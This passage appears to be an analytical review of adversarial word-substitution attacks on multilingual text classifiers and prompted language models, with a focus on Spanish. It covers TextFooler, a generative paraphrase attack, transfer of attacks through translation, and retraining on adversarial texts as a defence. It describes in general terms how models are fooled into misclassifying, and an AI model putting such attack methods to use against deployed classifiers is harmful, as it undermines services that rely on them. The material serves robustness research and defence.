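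The table gives the average success rate of the adapted TextFooler in low-, medium- and high-resource languages. Glot500 is a multilingual encoder that covers about 500 languages. The Goldfish models here are the single-language ones trained on 1,000 megabytes of text.

| Model | SIB200, low | SIB200, medium | SIB200, high | Taxi1500, low | Taxi1500, medium | Taxi1500, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
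| XLM-R large | 39% | 34% | 26% | 58% | 64% | 58% |
| XLM-R base | 44% | 41% | 29% | 54% | 62% | 56% |
| Glot500 | 42% | 45% | 33% | 52% | 58% | 54% |
| Goldfish | 50% | 45% | 34% | 65% | 73% | 70% |
| mBERT | 57% | 50% | 45% | 63% | 72% | 68% |

On SIB200, all five models were more robust to the attack in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones. This gap didn't always show in their accuracy on unattacked text. For example, XLM-R large classified 88% of the test texts correctly in the low-resource languages and 89% in the high-resource ones, but the attack succeeded one and a half times as often in the low-resource languages.

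The models may be more robust in languages that make up more of their training data. But fastText vectors trained on little text may also produce stranger replacements, which would make the attack harsher in low-resource languages. The success rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

The pattern disappears on Taxi1500, where the medium-resource languages do worst with every model in the table. Attack success rates in the high-resource languages are also 21 to 36 points higher than on SIB200, probably because the classifiers were weaker to begin with. XLM-R large classified only 71% of the Taxi1500 test texts correctly in those languages, and low-confidence predictions are easier to change. Testing Spanish only on Bible passages would probably make a model look much more fragile than testing it on news and travel texts.

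Lent's tables give no separate figure for Spanish. The 26% average for XLM-R large has a spread of 11 points. If that is the standard deviation $s$ across the $n = 7$ languages, then each language's rate $x_i$ satisfies

$$|x_i - \bar{x}| \leq s\sqrt{n-1} = 11 \times 2.45 \approx 27$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average. The table alone would therefore allow a Spanish rate anywhere from 0% to 53%, although something between 15% and 37% is a better guess.

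The 26% average may be slightly low for Spanish. A second table adds traditional Chinese to the seven languages, and the average for XLM-R large falls to 24%. If each language has equal weight, the rate for traditional Chinese is about $8 \times 24 - 7 \times 26 = 10$%, or between 3% and 18% allowing for rounding. Simplified Chinese is already among the seven. If it was equally hard to attack, the other six languages would average about 29%.

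### How good the altered texts were

The attack changed 14% of the words on average, about three in a 21-word text. Speakers of English, Chinese, Hindi, Bengali, Hungarian, Danish, Norwegian and Haitian Creole each rated ten altered SIB200 texts. They judged that 75 of the 80 (93.75%) kept their original topic. In one of the exceptions, the attack replaced "people" with "tourists", which could turn a science text into a travel text.

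The quality of the language was worse. The raters found 36.25% of the texts fluent and grammatical and 31.25% awkward but grammatical, and the other 32.5% contained grammatical errors. Only 36.25% of the texts differed from the originals purely by synonyms, and the rest contained typos, wrong inflections, antonyms or other noise.

If a valid adversarial example needs only to be grammatical and keep its label, between 49 and 54 of the 80 texts qualify. The exact number depends on how many of the five texts that lost their topic were also ungrammatical. At those proportions, the 26% success rate for XLM-R large would fall to about 16% to 18% if only valid examples counted.

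The Spanish rate could well be lower, because Spanish has far more word endings for an attack to get wrong than English and Chinese, the only well-resourced languages in the ratings. Topic labels are also unusually likely to remain correct after a text is edited. Changing "sin defectos" ("without flaws") to "con defectos" ("with flaws") in a camera review reverses its sentiment but not its topic. The 93.75% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to Spanish sentiment classifiers.

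### Spanish-only models

Lent compared monolingual and multilingual models, which bears on whether a Spanish-only classifier would be safer than a multilingual one. In the well-resourced languages, the monolingual Goldfish models resisted the attack better than mBERT on SIB200, although they are smaller (125 million parameters against 197 million), and slightly worse on Taxi1500. Both versions of XLM-R, which is multilingual, resisted the attack better than Goldfish on both datasets.

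Covering a few related languages didn't reliably help either. Lent also tested encoders for Indian languages, Slavic languages and minority languages of China. These encoders didn't consistently beat single-language models of similar size, and they seldom beat the larger multilingual ones.

Lent concludes that single-language models can't be relied on for security, because most languages lack the text needed to train larger ones. That argument is weaker for Spanish, since BETO and the MarIA models were trained on far more than 1,000 megabytes of text. Lent tested neither, so it is unknown whether they would match XLM-R.

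Lent also notes that safety training tends to be weaker in less-resourced languages, a separate problem from the misclassifications measured here.

### Prompted models on Spanish and English

An experiment on XNLI, the inference test with parallel items, allows a closer comparison of Spanish and English. Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning*, altered XNLI items in six languages and gave them to two prompted models. The models' accuracy before the attack was:

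| Language | Gemini 1.5 Flash | LLaMA 3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 73% | 52% |
| Spanish | 73% | 41% |
| Greek | 70% | 45% |
| French | 69% | 43% |
| Bulgarian | 67% | 47% |
| Thai | 56% | 34% |

The attack gave each token a 15% chance of replacement and took the new words from a BERT model for that language. Unlike TextFooler, it doesn't rank the words or search for replacements that change the model's answer, so a real attacker could probably do more harm with the same number of changes.

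After the attack, Gemini's accuracies in the six languages were within 4 points of each other. Spanish and English had both started at 73%, so their losses differed by at most about 4 points. Thai had started 17 points lower than Spanish, so Spanish lost at least 13 points more than Thai.

These results show no sign of a large robustness gap between Spanish and English, but Ioannou and colleagues used only 200 items per language. With that many items, the 95% interval for an accuracy between 30% and 70% extends 6 to 7 points either way. They ran the items 25 times, which measures how much the model's answers vary but adds no evidence about other texts.

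Some of the apparent errors may also have been correct answers. After the attack, Gemini overwhelmingly chose "neutral" in most languages, meaning that the second sentence neither follows from nor contradicts the first. Ioannou and colleagues think the model was choosing a safe answer when uncertain. But replacing a word can easily change the correct answer to "neutral".

Suppose an item pairs "El hombre compró un coche" ("The man bought a car") with "El hombre compró un vehículo" ("The man bought a vehicle"). The second sentence follows from the first. If the BERT model replaces "vehículo" with "libro" ("book"), the second sentence no longer follows and the right answer becomes "neutral", but the test would still count that answer as an error. Native speakers would have to relabel a sample of the altered items to show how much of Gemini's loss came from real mistakes.

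The results for LLaMA are harder to interpret. Its accuracy held up best in English, but it seemed less robust in Spanish and French than in Greek and Thai. Ioannou and colleagues found this surprising, since Spanish and French are closer to English and have more training text.

This may be partly because the attack's effect was measured as the percentage by which accuracy fell. With three possible answers, guessing scores about 33%. LLaMA scored 34% in Thai, where it answered "entailment" to almost everything, so the attack had little room to lower its accuracy. In Spanish, the model scored only about 8 points above guessing.

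Suppose the attack lowered the English score from 52% to 48% and the Spanish score from 41% to 37%. The relative falls of 8% and 10% look similar, but English would have lost about a fifth of its margin over guessing, and Spanish about half. Because the Spanish margin is so small, the experiment mainly shows that LLaMA 3.2-3B was poor at this task in Spanish before anyone altered the text.

Ioannou and colleagues also report that Gemini's answers under attack varied less from run to run in languages with syntax closer to English. Its answers in Spanish should therefore be relatively consistent, but consistent answers can still be wrong. LLaMA's answers in Thai, for example, were fairly consistent but mostly wrong.

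Both models date from 2024. The newest model in the study, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash from May 2025, was tested only on law exams in English and German. Its accuracy on the English multiple-choice questions was 74%, compared with 48% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Because accuracy can change that much between versions, the Spanish results for the older model are a poor guide to how current models perform.

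### A generative attack on multilingual classifiers

*A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers* tested a more conventional model, the small multilingual encoder DistilBERT. The researchers trained it to classify Amazon reviews in English, German, French and Spanish, and tweets in the same four languages plus Arabic.

The generative attack trains a model in advance, so it can write a set of altered versions of a new text without the search that attacks like TextFooler run each time. The researchers first trained mT5, a multilingual text generator, to paraphrase sentences. They then trained it further to write paraphrases that fool the victim model but keep the original language, stay close to the original meaning, and resemble its earlier paraphrases in style. Because the attack is white-box, meaning it needs access to the victim model's internals, an outsider couldn't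 use it directly on a Spanish service that returns only labels.

For comparison, the researchers adapted two English attacks, CLARE and BAE, as mCLARE and mBAE. mCLARE can replace, insert or merge tokens, while mBAE can only replace them. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if it changed the victim model's label and the altered text passed automatic checks on similarity, fluency and language.

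The generator produced 32 candidates per text and clearly beat both adapted attacks when they had few queries. In many cases, at least one adapted attack overtook the generator, but only after 512, 1,024 or more queries. Performance was fairly consistent across languages, except for Arabic and, to a lesser extent with the two adapted attacks, German. The paper does not name Spanish as an exception.

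This is reasonable evidence that the method transfers, because one attack procedure, trained on several languages at once, worked on Spanish as well as English. However, the texts had at most 32 tokens. The test sets also held only about 250 Spanish reviews and 300 Spanish tweets, so the margin of error for a single success rate can be around 6 points.

The automatic checks also let through texts whose correct label had changed. One French review called a new battery disappointing and barely better than the old one. The generator turned this into "C'est une batterie neuve qui est bien mieux que mon ancienne batterie" ("It's a new battery that is much better than my old battery"). The classifier correctly changed its answer from negative to positive, but the paper presents the text as a successful attack.

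mBAE did something similar in English when it changed "I love that it keeps the wine cold" to "I doubt that it keeps the wine cold". The similarity score was 0.92, far above the threshold of 0.6. Spanish texts passed through the same checks, so the Spanish success rates probably include reversals of this kind too.

### Whether inflected languages are weaker

Spanish has more word endings than English, so it would help to know whether models are generally weaker in highly inflected languages. A 2021 study of Russian seems at first to be evidence that they are.

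*Experiments with adversarial attacks on text genres* used TextFooler against XLM-R classifiers that sorted English and Russian texts into ten genres, such as news, fiction and reviews. The attack used fastText vectors for both languages. With up to 50 candidate replacements per word, it changed the predicted genre of 35.8% of the English texts and 51.4% of the Russian ones.

The 744 broken Russian texts are 51.4% of all 1,447 texts in the Russian training set, including those the classifier got wrong before the attack, so these figures aren't attack success rates as defined earlier. According to the paper, the classifier was also more accurate in Russian, which gave the attack more Russian texts to break.

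Another experiment in the paper makes it possible to estimate the usual rate. There the researchers altered misclassified texts to make the classifier give the right answer. They succeeded with 254 English texts (37.2%) and 328 Russian ones (59.3%). If these are percentages of all the misclassified texts, about 683 English texts and 553 Russian texts were misclassified at the start:

| | English | Russian |
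|---|---|---|
| All texts (implied by the percentages) | about 1,265 | 1,447 |
| Misclassified before the attack | about 683 | about 553 |
| Correctly classified before the attack | about 582 | about 894 |
| Broken by the attack | 453 | 744 |
| Share of all texts | 35.8% | 51.4% |
| Share of correctly classified texts | about 78% | about 83% |

On this estimate, the gap shrinks from nearly 16 points to about 5. English may even have the higher success rate, because the paper's description of the data lists only 1,184 English training texts. With that total, the English rate would be about 90%, higher than the Russian rate.

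The number of words the attack had to change also doesn't suggest that Russian is more vulnerable than English. Successful attacks on news texts changed a median of 10 words in English and 21 in Russian. For personal writing such as diaries and blogs, the medians were 18 in English and 6 in Russian. Five of the ten genres took more changes in Russian, three took fewer and two took the same number. The English and Russian texts weren't translations of each other, so differences in length and content may explain much of the variation.

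In contrast to the raw Russian figures, all the attacks in the generative study did poorly on Arabic, but they also had little Arabic training data. The collection used to train the paraphraser had about 6,500 usable Arabic sentences, compared with 85,000 in Spanish and 158,000 in English. The researchers sampled the Arabic pairs repeatedly to balance the languages, but this didn't add new ways to rephrase a sentence.

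The choice of model can also matter more than the language, as the Arabic vowel-mark experiment by Alajmi and colleagues suggests.

Turkish builds long words out of many endings, so it should be a good test of the idea. Ioannou and colleagues replaced words at a higher rate of 30% in a question-answering test, and another language model scored Gemini 1.5 Flash's answers from 1 to 5. The average score fell by about the same amount in Turkish (1.09 points, from 4.61 to 3.52) and English (1.06 points, from 4.94 to 3.88). It fell less, by 0.61 points, in Thai, which barely inflects its words. The test didn't include Spanish.

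On this evidence, rich inflection doesn't reliably predict a high success rate. Even a real effect in Russian might not carry over to Spanish, because Spanish nouns, unlike Russian ones, have no case endings. A better test would compare the separate success rates for Lent's 45 languages with both the number of forms a typical word has and the amount of text in that language in the model's training data. Otherwise, a weakness caused by too little training text could be wrongly attributed to a language's many endings.

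### Translating English adversarial texts into Spanish

The attacks described so far test method transfer. Measuring example transfer, from an English adversarial text to its Spanish translation, needs some extra controls.

Translation causes errors of its own. Lent translated texts in well-resourced languages into Zulu and back, without searching for words that would fool the model, and XLM-R large then misclassified 11% of the SIB200 texts and 18% of the Taxi1500 texts. Translating once from English into Spanish should do less damage, but an example transfer rate of 5% or 10% could still be just translation noise.

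The original English texts therefore need translating too:

$$\text{example transfer rate} = \frac{\text{translated adversarial texts that the model misclassifies}}{\text{adversarial texts whose translated original it classifies correctly}}$$

Suppose 200 English adversarial texts fool a multilingual classifier, and the classifier correctly classifies the Spanish translations of 180 of the originals. If it misclassifies 27 of the 180 corresponding adversarial texts when they are translated into Spanish, the transfer rate is 27/180, or 15%.

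A second control would replace the same number of words in each English original with random synonyms and translate the result. If the classifier misclassified 9% of those translations, only about 6 percentage points of the 15% would be due to the attack's choice of words.

Badly worded adversarial texts may be the most likely to survive translation. A word and its natural synonym often translate to the same Spanish word, which removes the substitution, but a strange replacement is more likely to stay strange. TextFooler's phrase "testify the ransom money" could become "testificar el dinero del rescate", which is just as odd in Spanish. Raters should therefore check both the Spanish versions and the English originals before anyone counts an attack as a successful transfer, since a text whose correct label had already changed in English would appear to transfer perfectly.

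### Retraining on adversarial texts

A common defence is to attack a classifier, add the successful adversarial texts to its training data with their original labels, and train it again. After XLM-R was retrained this way in the genre study, its accuracy on separate test texts rose from 74.7% to 79.6% in English but barely changed in Russian, going from 76.0% to 75.6%.

English accuracy rose most when the attack considered only 15 candidates per word. With 30 or 50 candidates, the attack succeeded on more texts, but training on the resulting texts raised accuracy only to 77.1% and 77.6%, respectively. The researchers conclude that the quality of the adversarial texts matters more than their number, which is plausible because the extra candidates are further in meaning from the original words.

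The average also includes a decline for some texts. The F1 score for English advertising and other promotional texts rose from 0.50 to 0.89, but the score for legal texts fell from 0.80 to 0.65. A Spanish company retraining a classifier for contracts might care more about the legal score than about overall accuracy.

These scores measure performance on unaltered texts. The paper also argues that the new classifier is more robust because the earlier attacks no longer succeed on the texts in its enlarged training set. But a classifier can be expected to do well on texts it was just trained on. Measuring robustness requires a fresh attack on texts that weren't used in training.

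Two experiments from earlier sections come closer to that, and the table lists them with the genre study. The SpanBERT figures are F1 scores on questions with wrong word endings, and the BLOOM figures are scores for finding names in Spanish text with misspellings.

| Model and language | Ordinary text, before → after retraining | Altered text, before → after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, English genres | 74.7 → 79.6 | Not reported |
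| XLM-R, Russian genres | 76.0 → 75.6 | Not reported |
| SpanBERT, English questions | 88.5 → 86.8 | 69.5 → 82.8 |
| BLOOM, Spanish names | 66.4 → about 64.4 | 56.8 → about 59.5 |

In the last two rows, retraining lowered scores on ordinary text by about 2 points, but SpanBERT gained far more from it than BLOOM did. Only the BLOOM result is for Spanish, and it covers ordinary misspellings rather than an attack. Neither row shows how well retraining would work against a Spanish synonym attack.

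Retraining can do harm if the added texts no longer match their labels. Suppose an attack replaces "sin" (without) with "con" (with) in a review that describes a film as without flaws, and the new training set keeps the label "positive". This trains the classifier to treat flaws as a sign of a positive review. In Lent's ratings, 5 of the 80 texts no longer clearly had their original topic, so about 6% of a training set made that way might have doubtful labels. The share could be larger for Spanish sentiment.

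Spanish adversarial texts take more work to produce than English ones, so it would be useful if retraining a model on English adversarial texts also protected it in Spanish. This might work with a multilingual model, since Ioannou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which training across languages slightly improved robustness. But the model might learn to tolerate only particular English substitutions, such as "lousy" for "poor", which may not help it with "pésima" for "mala". None of the retraining experiments in the table retrained a model on English adversarial texts and then attacked it in Spanish, so they don't show whether the protection carries over.

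A tester could find out by training four versions of the same multilingual classifier. The first would have no added texts. The second would have extra ordinary English texts, because more training data can help by itself. The third and fourth would have the same number of adversarial texts, with the third's in English and the fourth's in Spanish. The tester would then run a new Spanish attack on all four, using reviews that none of them had seen.

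Suppose the attack succeeds 40% of the time on the first version, 39% on the second, 34% on the third and 25% on the fourth. English retraining would then lower the Spanish success rate by 6 points and Spanish retraining by 15, so English retraining would give 40% of the protection that Spanish retraining does. One of those 6 points could come from having more English text. The comparison should also include each version's accuracy on ordinary Spanish reviews, because a classifier that has become worse at Spanish may get only the easier reviews right, leaving the attack only those to break.
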